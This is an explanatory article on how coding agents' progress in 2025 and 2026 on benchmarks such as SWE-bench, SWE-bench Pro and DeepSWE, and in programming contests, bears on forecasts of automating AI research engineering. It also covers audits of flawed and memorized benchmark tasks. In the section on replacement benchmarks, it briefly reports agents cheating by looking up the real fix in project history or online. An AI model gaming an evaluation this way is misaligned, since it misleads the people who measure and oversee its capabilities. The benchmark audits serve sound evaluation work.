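# What coding agents' progress in 2025 and 2026 shows about when AI could automate AI research engineering

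## Research engineering and the milestone of full coding automation

Research engineering is the work of building and running the software used in artificial intelligence (AI) research. At companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop the most capable AI models, research engineers write the code for experiments, maintain the systems that train models on thousands of chips, track down bugs, and build the tests that measure what a finished model can do. In 2025 and 2026 these companies increasingly handed the coding to coding agents, which are AI systems that write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input. Agents came close to the maximum score on the standard software benchmarks, won programming contests and began writing most of the code at leading labs. Many people took this as a sign that AI would soon do all the engineering work of AI research,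 and that the research would then go much faster. Others answered that the engineering takes more than coding skill. Much of the dispute is about what research engineers spend their time on and what forecasters mean when they predict the automation of coding.

### What research engineers do

Anthropic's job advertisement *Research Engineer, Pretraining Scaling (London)* describes one end of the range of research engineering jobs. The role is on the team that trains the company's production models. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text from an enormous amount of it. In one week, an engineer could run an experiment to shorten each training step, add support for longer inputs to the training code, and build a dashboard that shows whether a run is healthy. When something breaks, the engineer has to work out whether the cause is a faulty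 chip, the network, the evaluation software or the dynamics of training itself. During a model launch, that can mean working evenings and weekends. Anthropic warns applicants that the job is unusually operational, and it looks for people who would ideally divide their time about equally between research and engineering. Another Anthropic opening, in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, sounds calmer. Engineers there try an idea in a toy setting, repeat it at scale on a large model, and build tools that let colleagues experiment faster.

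David Owen (2024), in *Automation of AI R&D*, interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers about their daily work. All eight described engineering and debugging as important and time-consuming. Six stressed that choosing what to investigate matters enormously to a project, though it seemed to take little time. The engineering included building rough first versions of experiments, making mature systems faster, and fixing bugs. One interviewee expected to need about five rounds of debugging to get a fairly complex training method working. Another painstakingly kept a spreadsheet to organize training jobs. The interviews date from August 2024, before agents began writing much of the code, so how researchers divide their time has surely changed.

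Ordinary software work overlaps with research engineering, but programmers can usually tell more easily when it is done. A programmer who adds a payment page to an online shop can say in advance what the page should do and write a test for it. A training run can finish without an error message and still yield a worse model, and the fault may be in the code, the data, the hardware or the idea. Finding the fault may require another run. Some of the necessary knowledge is also hard to find. One of Owen's interviewees said that much of their work, on problems in large computing clusters, would not appear in a typical research paper, and another described reverse-engineering a chip's design to write faster code for it.

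Choosing research directions is nominally a separate job from research engineering. According to *Research scientist vs. research engineer*, scientists roughly come up with original ideas, and research engineers set up and run the experiments for them. Some teams don't separate the two. OpenAI's *Research Engineer / Research Scientist / AI Systems Engineer, RSI* is a single job advertisement for all three roles, with duties ranging from designing tests of research judgment to maintaining the software that agents run in. People in the field call the skill of choosing well among problems, experiments and results "research taste".

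*Toward an O*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, breaks AI R&D down more finely. It lists more than sixty tasks at frontier labs and groups them into six phases. Epoch AI's staff rated each task from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI does the task end to end with little or no human involvement. They call the ratings quite subjective. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an account of how its researchers use agents, adopts the same phases and briefly describes each one. Neither paper sorts the phases by how much coding they involve, but the descriptions allow a rough sorting.

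| Phase | What it covers | How much of it is coding |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Hardly any |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Little; a specification describes code that someone has yet to write |
| Build | Code and datasets | Mainly coding |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Partly; scripts and fixes, mixed with watching and operating machines |
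| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Partly; the analysis scripts are code, the interpretation is not |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Hardly any |

Research engineering includes Build and much of Run, which Epoch AI divides into monitoring runs in progress, keeping large clusters healthy, and keeping models available to users. Someone has to notice when a training run is going wrong and fix it, and the fix may not be a change to the code. So even an AI that codes perfectly could leave part of a research engineer's work undone.

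### How a coding agent works

A coding agent consists of a language model and a fairly simple program around it. Michael Bolin's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) explains the design of OpenAI's agent, Codex. The program assembles a prompt from the user's request, standing instructions, a description of the folder it is working in and a list of tools, mainly a terminal for running commands. The model then produces either a final reply or a request to use a tool, for instance to open a file, edit it or run the project's tests. If the model requests a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. The prompt for the next attempt therefore includes the results of any failed test. This repeats, sometimes hundreds of times, until the model produces a final reply. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the program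 condenses the history when it nears the limit. The main product is usually the changed files, which the final reply describes.

The skill comes from training, above all from reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, each attempt is scored, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Coding suits this method because a computer can score attempts by running tests. Each task needs an environment, a contained software setting in which the model can act, and Anthropic hires research engineers to build these. The method is harder to use where nobody can write a test. For example, it may take months to learn whether an experiment was worth running, if it becomes clear at all. This is one reason to expect agents to improve faster at Build than at Decide.

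### Superhuman coder and Automated Coder

The two definitions of full coding automation that dominate the debate both come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, depicted AI taking over AI research within a few years. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which accompanied the scenario, defines a superhuman coder as an AI system that can do the coding tasks of AI research in any human researcher's area of expertise. Using 5% of its computing power, an AI company could run 30 times as many of these agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average complete the tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. Speed here refers to the time taken to finish a task, not how fast the model produces text.

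With those numbers, a company with 200 research engineers would have 6,000 agents, each working 30 times as fast as its best engineer. If the work could be divided perfectly among them, they would do as much as 180,000 copies of that engineer.

The definition of a superhuman coder covers only coding tasks, which include "experiment implementation but not ideation/prioritization". Lifland and Jurkovic expected the first such system to at least match the median frontier researcher in research taste, meaning judgment about what to try next, but the definition does not require this.

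In December 2025 the group moved to a weaker milestone, the Automated Coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes this as an AI that can fully automate a leading AI project's coding work. An AI qualifies if a present-day project with no human coders, using 5% of its computing power to run the AI, would move as fast as it would with its human coders and no AI. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) describes the milestone as the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the time of that update, the group's two lead forecasters had median dates of mid-2028 and mid-2030 for the Automated Coder.

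The working test for an Automated Coder compares agents without engineers to engineers without agents. A lab could be indifferent between the two and still do much better with both together, so it could have an Automated Coder by definition and keep paying its engineers. That makes the test easier to pass than "fully automate" suggests, since the phrase implies that human coders would have nothing left to contribute. An Automated Coder falls even further short of a superhuman coder, which has to outperform the human staff many hundreds of times over, rather than just equal it, on the same share of computing power.

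Neither milestone amounts to automated AI research. The AI Futures Project defines a separate stage for that, the superhuman AI researcher, whose research taste matches that of the top human researcher. The blog Planned Obsolescence sets a comparable bar, which is met when the leading company could fire all its technical employees and its rate of progress would fall by less than 25%. The blog also notes that, for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast time to reach it. Forecasters who seem to disagree about AI may therefore only be predicting the dates of different milestones.

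### The inference from coding to faster research

People who cite coding agents as evidence of a coming acceleration argue that agents code well, so they can do research engineering, and AI research will therefore speed up.

The claim that agents code well rests partly on direct observation, but most of the measurements come from benchmarks and contests. These results support the claim only if the test problems resemble those programmers face, the answers were not in the model's training data, and code that passes the tests is also code a team could keep and build on.

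Extrapolating from coding benchmarks to research engineering assumes that AIs will gain the skills the benchmarks leave out at the same time or soon after. Lifland and Jurkovic tried to list what an AI would still need to become a superhuman coder once it had reached the practical ceiling on RE-Bench, a set of short AI research tasks with automatic scoring. It would have to complete tasks that take people about a month, and change more than 20,000 lines in codebases of over 500,000. It would also have to work from a vague description of the goal without ready-made tests, handle several connected projects at once, such as a training pipeline and the data analysis that depends on it, and know the specialized work of a frontier lab. They treated these as gaps that AI progress would close one after another, most of them fairly quickly. A sceptic can accept the whole list but doubt that the gaps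 will close quickly, because automatic training signals are scarcest for tasks with vague goals and no tests.

Automating coding would speed up research only if coding is a large part of what holds it back. Six of Owen's eight interviewees thought that agents able to pass two sample tests, one on implementing an experiment and one on debugging, would automate a significant part of AI research and development. Some of their descriptions implied that this part was about half of researchers' hours. One cautioned that hours are a poor guide, since the effect on progress could be much greater or much smaller. OpenAI argues that the effect could be smaller because a failure at any stage can hold up the whole research process, and because the least automatable tasks take up more of people's effort and become the bottleneck as agents take over other tasks. Computing power is another limit. An experiment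 that needs a thousand chips for a week still needs them even if the code took ten minutes to write. The AI Futures Project, which expects full coding automation fairly soon, also expects further gains in coding to matter less and less once experiments are waiting for chips.

Someone may accept that agents will do all the coding and still expect AI research to speed up only modestly. Research could also speed up a good deal before anyone has built an Automated Coder, because engineers with agents get more work done.

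### Four quantities that are easy to confuse

Public discussion often treats several measures of progress as one. They have different units and can move at very different rates.

*Time horizon* measures what an AI can do alone. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It timed skilled people on a collection of tasks, ran AI models on the same tasks, and found the task length at which each model succeeds half the time. A model with an eight-hour time horizon has a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person eight hours, though the model may need only minutes. The horizon is shorter if the required success rate is 80%. Epoch AI regards the measure as a proxy because the tasks leave out much of the complexity of research, such as coordinating five projects at once with no clear criterion of success.

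*Coding uplift* is the factor by which AI speeds up coding work. If AI cuts an engineer's four-hour job to one hour, the uplift on that job is 4. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project thinks uplift is a much better trend to extrapolate than time horizon, "if only we had the data".

*Researcher uplift* is the factor by which AI raises a researcher's whole output, including the thinking, reading and talking that involve no code. Thomas Kwa (2026), in a note for METR, distinguishes serial uplift from parallel uplift. A serial uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as having every researcher do everything three times as fast, and a parallel uplift of 3 means that it is as useful as having three times as many researchers. Serial uplift is worth more than parallel uplift of the same size because some work can't start until other work is finished.

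*Research speedup* is the factor by which AI raises a lab's overall rate of progress. It is normally the lowest of the three measures because progress depends on computing power as well as people. In Kwa's simplest case, researchers spent half their time coding before AI, and AI helps only with coding. A lab with a coding uplift of 8 would then have a researcher uplift of about 2.8 and a research speedup of about 1.8.

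Even a single person's estimate shifts with the wording of the question. When METR (2026) surveyed people about their use of AI tools, the median respondent reported working 3 times as fast, but said their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. Part of the difference probably comes from code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. Kwa gives the example of a tool at METR that diagrams how all the tasks in a project depend on one another.

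## Benchmarks of ordinary software engineering

The most widely used measure of coding agents has been SWE-bench, a collection of real bug reports and feature requests from open-source software. Top scores rose from 2% on the original version in October 2023 to more than 95% on a cleaned-up version in June 2026. Much of that rise reflects real skill, but some may come from answers the models had already seen. Maintainers might also still reject a patch that passes the tests.

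### How SWE-bench works

Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *SWE-bench* from about 90,000 pull requests in 12 popular Python projects. A pull request is a proposed code change that other programmers review before merging it into a shared codebase. The researchers kept the merged requests that resolved a reported issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests on the code before and after each change and dropped every request for which no test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks.

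For each task, the model gets the text of the report and the full code from before the fix, which averages 438,000 lines. It has to produce a patch, which specifies the lines to change. The human fixes average 33 lines. The grading program applies the model's patch and runs tests that the model has not seen. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the bug is gone. The rest, typically about 50, passed before and must still pass, so a fix that breaks something else gets no credit.

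One task concerns Django, a toolkit for building websites. Django checked new usernames against the pattern `^[\w.@+-]+$`, which was meant to allow only letters, digits and a few symbols. Robert Grosse reported in *UsernameValidator allows trailing newline in usernames* that in Python the closing `$` also matches just before a line break at the end of the text, so a username followed by a line break would be accepted. He suggested ending the pattern with `\Z`, which matches only at the end of the text. An agent might open the file, make that change in both of Django's username checks and test a few names.

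Debian's *test_validators.py*, a later copy of Django's test file, lists names that Django should accept, such as "joe" and "jean-marc", and names it should reject, including "trailingnewline" followed by a line break. The old code accepts that last name, so the test fails until the code uses `\Z`. A patch that also banned hyphens would fail on "jean-marc".

Grosse's report already contains the diagnosis, the location and the fix. Many other reports contain less, but in every task someone has already noticed and written down that something is wrong or missing.

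### From 2% to 95%

In the original experiment the best model, Anthropic's Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A search program chose the files, and the model wrote its patch in one go without running anything, so it was not working as an agent. When Jimenez and colleagues gave it the files that the human had edited, it still resolved only 4.8%. Later models could search the code and run it, so the rise in scores is partly due to the software around them. That software still affects scores. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports a significant improvement after a major upgrade to the test setup in February 2026.

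The cleaned-up version, SWE-bench Verified, dates from August 2024. OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the tasks, with three engineers reviewing each one, and remove those with vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* classifies 196 of the remaining 500 tasks as taking under 15 minutes to fix and only 45 as taking more than an hour. About nine in ten would therefore take a person an hour or less.

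In early 2025 the best models resolved 40 to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). By February 2026 the top score was 80.9%. According to a table of developers' figures in R&D World (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% and its successor, Claude Mythos 5, scored 95.5% in June. By then OpenAI had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Vals AI, which runs its own tests of models, has archived it, and Epoch AI now labels it "Flawed".

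### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

OpenAI explained its decision in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The top score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models' limitations or to flaws in the benchmark. It audited 138 tasks, 27.6% of the set, that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every problem they flagged. At least 59.4% of the 138 tasks had flaws that made them extremely difficult or impossible for any model or person to solve.

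In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests were too narrow and rejected working solutions that differed in some detail from the original. One task, from the code checker pylint, came with tests that import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description never mentions that name, so a programmer who solved the problem but called the function something else would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the description left out. One task, from the mathematics library SymPy, was based on a pull request that fixed three issues. The model received the description of only one, but the tests covered all three. Another 5.1% of tasks had other problems.

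These percentages apply to tasks that a strong model often failed, where unfair tests would be most common. OpenAI did not audit the other 362 tasks. The 82 tasks known to be flawed make up about 16% of the whole benchmark.

OpenAI also looked for contamination, the presence of a benchmark's tasks or answers in a model's training data. It had GPT-5 question three other models over 15 turns per task, varying its approach to draw out anything they had memorized. All three reproduced some of the material. GPT-5.2 wrote out the exact fix for one Django task after seeing a snippet of the description. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of the username task, produced the description and the change from `$` to `\Z`, including the line numbers. OpenAI did not report how many tasks each model had memorized or estimate how many points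 this added to their scores.

In 2023, Jimenez and colleagues found little sign that models were recalling solutions from their training data. Most of the models they tested did about as well on issues from after the start of 2023 as on older ones. But scores were below 5%, so memorization could have raised them by only a few percentage points.

### Saturation, contamination and flawed tests

A benchmark is saturated when top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer distinguishes between models, though the scores may still be accurate. Contamination makes scores unreliable, whether they are high or low. If a model gets 30% of the tasks right by remembering the answers, its score is contaminated even though the benchmark is far from saturated.

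Overly strict tests lower scores by marking correct work as wrong. They also reduce the highest score a model can realistically reach, and scores that level off just below that limit can look like a slowdown in AI progress. Contamination raises scores, because a model can pass without having worked out the answer. It can also help a model pass an overly strict test. For example, a model that remembers the name `get_annotation` passes a test that an equally good programmer who didn't remember it would fail. OpenAI saw something like this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company's auditors considered almost impossible. On one of them, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter from a later Django release. The tests required that parameter, but the task description didn't.

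If 82 of the 500 tasks are close to impossible on the information given, a model that didn't see the answers in training should level off at around 84%. A model that scores 95.5% fails only about 23 tasks, so it must have passed roughly 60 of the flawed ones. It may have memorized the answers or become good at guessing the names a project's programmers would choose. Either way, the last ten points are poor evidence of better engineering. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, reports that SWE-bench's creators put the saturation point at 87 to 95%, which the top models have now reached.

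### The replacements and their own faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which the data company Scale AI had released in September 2025. Its public part has 731 tasks in four programming languages, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. According to *SWE-Bench Pro* (2025), the benchmark includes at most 100 tasks from each project so that none dominates, and human reviewers added missing requirements to the task descriptions. OpenAI's probes found much less contamination in SWE-bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But the top score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

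In July 2026 OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a second audit, in which an automated filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final judgement, and this review found 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. Many of the faults were familiar, such as tests that were too strict and descriptions that omitted requirements. Some tests also checked too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents found it in 4.1%.

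An independent audit had reached a harsher verdict months earlier. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, published the day after OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, checked 100 random tasks with help from Claude and found that lenient tests were the most common fault. One task was to let people register for a forum without an email address, but the tests always supplied one. In another, the tests preserved an old bug, so an agent that implemented the feature correctly would fail. The random sample could reveal lenient tests that OpenAI's first audit was likely to miss, because that audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, and those were unlikely to have lenient tests.

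A third check came from Datacurve, a company with a competing benchmark. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5* reports that, by Datacurve's count, SWE-bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts it reviewed. The Center for AI Safety also caught some agents cheating by looking up the real fix in the project's stored history or on the internet, and had to block both routes. These audits make the 80.3% score hard to interpret. If 30% of the tasks are broken, at least ten points of the score come from those tasks, and some of those points are for unfinished work.

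Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex scored 64% on version 2.0 in December 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025), and Claude Mythos 5 reached 88% on version 2.1 six months later. Scores were lower on newer versions. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives a top score of 43.5% on version 3.0, by Claude Opus 5. On version 4.0, The Next Web (2026) reports a rise from 37.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 57.9% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Scores from different versions do not form a single trend, since Claude Opus 5 also gets 52.3% on version 4.0 in OpenAI's comparison, which Vellum reproduces, compared with its 43.5% on version 3.0.

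Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, addresses contamination more directly by using 113 new tasks to which no project has ever merged a solution, according to Epoch AI's *DeepSWE*. Its hand-written graders check what the program does, not how the code is arranged. At launch, GPT-5.5 led with 70%, 16 points ahead of the next model, although it trails Claude Opus 4.8 by more than 10 points on SWE-bench Pro. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 74.1% on version 1.1, according to InfoQ (2026). Cognition's FrontierCode applies the standards of production software. Claude Fable 5, the general-release version of Mythos 5, scored 29.3% on it in June 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

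| Benchmark | Score of a leading model | Model and date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 95.5% | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | R&D World |
| SWE-bench Pro | 80.3% | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.0% | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | R&D World |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 57.9% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | The Next Web |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 74.1% | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | InfoQ |
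| FrontierCode | 29.3% | Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | The Decoder |

These figures may already be a little low. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a further improvement in coding.

### Would the maintainers accept the code?

Even a fair test checks only whether code works. A project's maintainers also care whether it is readable, follows the project's conventions and leaves everything else intact. METR had four active maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) review 296 patches by five AI models, covering 95 tasks, as if deciding whether to merge them. METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and the maintainers did not know which patches were written by AI.

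The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would score 50%. After this correction, the models still scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, and roughly half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged. The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or did not fix the problem.

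METR also converted the results into time horizons at a 50% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about 50 minutes when judged by the automatic tests and about 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. METR warns that such estimates are unstable because SWE-bench tasks differ little in length, but it considers the large gap robust. It is much less sure whether maintainers' acceptance is also rising more slowly than test scores.

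The result is not necessarily a fixed limit. The agents had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after review, and METR thinks better prompting could resolve many of the problems. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also well behind those of late 2026. Its main gain over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality, so the gap between passing tests and meeting production standards may already have been closing. But Fable 5 scores about 80% on SWE-bench Pro and 29.3% on FrontierCode, which suggests that this gap was still large in June 2026. Part of the difference may be because FrontierCode's tasks are harder.

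### What carries over to research engineering

Flawed grading and memorized solutions cannot plausibly explain a rise from 2% to 95%. The best evidence is DeepSWE, where agents solve about three quarters of the tasks and could not have seen the solutions in an existing project. Given a clear description, an existing codebase and tests that show whether the job is done, a leading agent will now usually produce a change that works. Research engineers do plenty of work like this, such as adding an option to the training code, speeding up a data loader, or fixing a bug that a colleague has already traced. Most of it belongs to what Epoch AI calls the Build phase.

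The size of the codebase no longer looks like much of an obstacle. SWE-bench projects average 438,000 lines, close to the 500,000 in Lifland and Jurkovic's list of what a superhuman coder would have to handle. But SWE-bench tasks are much smaller than those on the list, which include changes of more than 20,000 lines, about 600 times the average SWE-bench fix, and work that takes a person a month. Most SWE-bench tasks take a person less than an hour.

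Agents also don't have to find the problem themselves. Grosse noticed the username bug, explained it and proposed a fix before any model saw it. An engineer whose training run produces a worse model without any obvious error gets no such report. SWE-bench has no tasks where the fault could lie outside the code, or where the engineer must first decide what a good result would look like.

Saturated benchmarks are also weak evidence about dates, because scores near the ceiling cannot show how fast ability is still growing. SWE-bench Pro is more informative. Scores on it rose 57 points in eight months, which, even allowing for generous grading, supports Lifland and Jurkovic's expectation that agents will close the remaining gaps quickly. But these benchmarks contain only tasks that a computer can score, and progress could be slower on the rest of the list.

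Newer software benchmarks are moving towards longer, more research-like tasks. Epoch AI's *FrontierSWE (v2)* describes a September 2026 set of 34 tasks that gives agents up to 20 hours for each. One task is to train a weather forecasting model. RE-Bench and CORE-Bench take their tasks from research itself.

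## Programming contests and what winning them shows

In a programming contest, people write short programs to solve puzzles within a time limit, and a computer scores them. Some models had seen answers to SWE-bench problems in training, but this is very unlikely in a live contest because the organizers set new problems each time. In 2025 an OpenAI system beat every human team in one major contest and came close to the top in two others. By August 2026 AI systems had outscored all the human contestants in two more.

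### The 2025 results

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is the world championship for school students. At IOI (2025), contestants had five hours to solve three problems on each of two days. OpenAI's system reached a gold-medal score and finished ahead of all but five of the 330 human contestants. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI system wins a gold medal-level score at the International Olympiad* (2025), the system competed in an online track with the students' time limit and their cap of 50 submissions. It combined several general-purpose models, none of which OpenAI had trained specially for the event.

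The IOI's *General Assembly Minutes of the Meetings* (2025) record the president telling delegates that one AI company was competing on site under supervision. Four others were competing elsewhere, and the IOI could not confirm how much humans had intervened in their work. OpenAI, which also sponsored the event, was presumably one of the four. The IOI's scientific committee said it would prefer AI companies to bring their hardware to the contest, where the IOI could monitor them.

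At the World Finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) in September 2025, 139 university teams had five hours to solve 12 problems. The winners, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to the results archive CPHOF. OpenAI's system solved all 12. OpenAI's Mostafa Rohaninejad, quoted in Willison (2025), said that the system chose which answers to submit and that its first submission was correct on 11 problems. The hardest problem took nine submissions. An official judge marked the system's submissions in parallel with the students' entries, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025).

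Google DeepMind entered a version of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) World Finals, where it solved 10 problems. It competed remotely and started ten minutes after the students (Lin and Cheng, 2025, *Gemini achieves gold-medal level at the International Collegiate Programming Contest World Finals*). Its total time would have put it second among the teams. ICPC confirmed that the solutions were correct but did not check the system that produced them.

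Both companies kept to the same five-hour limit as the students, but an AI system can do far more in that time. A student team is three people sharing one computer. Google had several Gemini agents propose solutions to a problem, run and test them, and then revise them based on all the agents' attempts. Lin and Cheng do not say how much computing power this used.

The third contest was the World Tour Finals of AtCoder, a Japanese contest organizer. AtCoder has an algorithm division, with exact answers, and a heuristic division, where no perfect answer is known and contestants spend hours improving their scores. In the 2025 heuristic final, OpenAI's model worked for ten hours without human help and came second. The Decoder's *An OpenAI AI model finished second in the AtCoder Heuristics World Finals* reports that a veteran competitor known as Psyho overtook the model near the end. heise online's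 *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) identifies Psyho as Przemysław Dębiak, a former OpenAI employee.

### The 2026 results

OpenAI's 2026 match at AtCoder was in the algorithm division, a different division from the contest it had lost. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that the system solved all five problems and scored 8,300 points, against 4,300 for the best human. The system had no internet access and consisted of a model comparable to GPT-5.6 and a small program that let it use more computing power on each problem. Borys Minaiev, who works on reasoning models at OpenAI, said the company could not have solved most of the problems six months earlier.

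The system solved one of the last two problems after about three hours and several failed attempts, and the other even later. Psyho commented that AI was no longer limited to either finding a solution quickly or being helpless. That persistence is relevant to research engineering, where an agent that gives up after its first few ideas would be of little use for debugging.

At the International Olympiad in Informatics in August 2026, a system built on Nvidia's Nemotron models scored 535.4 out of 600, above the gold-medal threshold of 361.12. The top student, Xu Qiwen of China, scored 498.27, according to People's Daily Online's *China wins 3 golds, 1 silver at informatics Olympiad* (2026). *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ginsburg, 2026) reports that the system worked during the contest under the same limits on time, internet access and submissions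 as the students.

ICPC scheduled its 2026 World Finals for 15 to 20 November in Dubai. No AI lab appears to have announced a result from them by early December.

### One problem in detail

No student team solved Problem C at the 2025 ICPC finals, but Gemini solved it within half an hour. Lin and Cheng describe the task as sending liquid through a network of ducts so that a set of reservoirs fills as quickly as possible. Each duct can be open, closed or partly open, so there are infinitely many settings.

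Suppose 10 litres of liquid a minute reach a junction with two ducts, which feed two reservoirs of equal size, A and B. Sending all the liquid through duct 1 would give A 9 litres a minute and B 1, while sending it all through duct 2 would give A 3 and B 7. To fill both reservoirs as soon as possible, a contestant has to maximize the flow into whichever one gets less. The best setting sends a third of the liquid through duct 1 and two thirds through duct 2, which gives each reservoir 5 litres a minute.

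A large network has far too many combinations to try. Gemini's solution gives each reservoir a priority value, say *w* for A and 1 − *w* for B, and values each duct by its weighted flow:

- Duct 1 is worth 9*w* + 1(1 − *w*) = 1 + 8*w*.
- Duct 2 is worth 3*w* + 7(1 − *w*) = 7 − 4*w*.

With the priorities fixed, the problem is easy because all the liquid should go through the more valuable duct. Dynamic programming, a standard method that builds up a solution from smaller parts, extends this to a whole network. The program then searches for the priorities that give the best option the lowest value. In the example this happens at *w* = 0.5, where both ducts are worth 5. The minimax theorem, a result from game theory, guarantees that this lowest value equals the best possible flow into the worse-off reservoir, which was also 5. The value of the best option forms a bowl when plotted against the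 priorities, so the program can find the bottom by repeatedly discarding part of the range.

Contestants get a written description of the problem, the format and maximum size of the input, and a few examples with answers. They don't have to decide whether the problem's goal is sensible. The judge runs each submitted program on other inputs, and a team gets credit only if the program answers all of them correctly and runs fast enough. If a team eventually solves a problem, its earlier wrong submissions add to its time. The readability of the code doesn't affect the score.

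### Why AI won contests early

Contest problems suit reinforcement learning especially well because their descriptions leave little to interpret, the programs are short, and a computer can mark each one in seconds. According to Lin and Cheng, Google trained Gemini on some of the hardest problems programmers have faced. Past contests provide plenty of problems, and the Nemotron project used 22,000.

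Automatic checking also helps during the contest. A system can write many candidate programs, compare their answers with those of a slow program simple enough to trust, and submit the best one. Ginsburg separates the effects of training and repeated attempts. On the 2025 IOI problems, a small Nemotron model scored 130 points before its contest training and 291 afterwards. A procedure that repeatedly generated, evaluated and refined solutions added slightly more than the training had, raising the score to 468, above the gold threshold of 438.3.

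That recipe doesn't deal with large codebases or research, so a gold-medal score may not be strong evidence of a model's wider engineering ability. OpenAI's results are better evidence because it used general-purpose models. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's IOI entry rose from the 49th percentile of contestants in 2024 to the 98th in 2025, even though the company had stopped training a special model for the event.

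### Contest skill and research engineering

| | Programming contest | Research engineering |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm design | Decides most problems | Matters for some tasks, such as making training code faster |
| Writing correct code quickly | Earns a better rank | Useful every day |
| Existing code | None | Often hundreds of thousands of lines |
| Goal | Exact and written down | Often vague |
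| Cost of a failed attempt | Seconds of computing and perhaps a time penalty | Up to days or weeks on many chips |
| Result of an attempt | Usually a clear verdict or score | Often noisy, with several possible causes |

Algorithm design and speed are also useful in AI research engineering. Speed matters even to the best human contestants. Xu told Raxmatullayeva (2026), in *From code to reasoning*, that he and other competitors spent more than two hours of a five-hour contest turning their solutions into code.

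A failed attempt can waste far more time and computing power in AI research than in a programming contest. OpenAI's system lost little by needing nine submissions for its hardest ICPC problem. If each attempt had been a week-long training run on a thousand chips, nine attempts would have taken about two months, and an engineer would have had to think much harder before each one. Contests give little practice at that kind of judgement.

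Programming contests also give little practice at interpreting uncertain results. If a contest program fails, the fault is in the program, but two training runs with identical code can finish with different scores because they started from different random numbers. An engineer may therefore need several runs to tell whether a change helped.

Heuristic contests come closer to research engineering. Sakana AI, a Japanese AI company that has entered them, says they pose a single problem based on industrial tasks such as logistics or factory scheduling, and last from four hours to two weeks. If the task is to plan delivery routes, for example, the score depends on the distance, and nobody may know the shortest possible plan. Contestants try an idea, measure the effect, keep or drop it, and decide when an approach can't be improved further. An engineer trying to speed up training code works in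 much the same way. But in a contest, the organizers choose what to measure, and each trial takes few resources.

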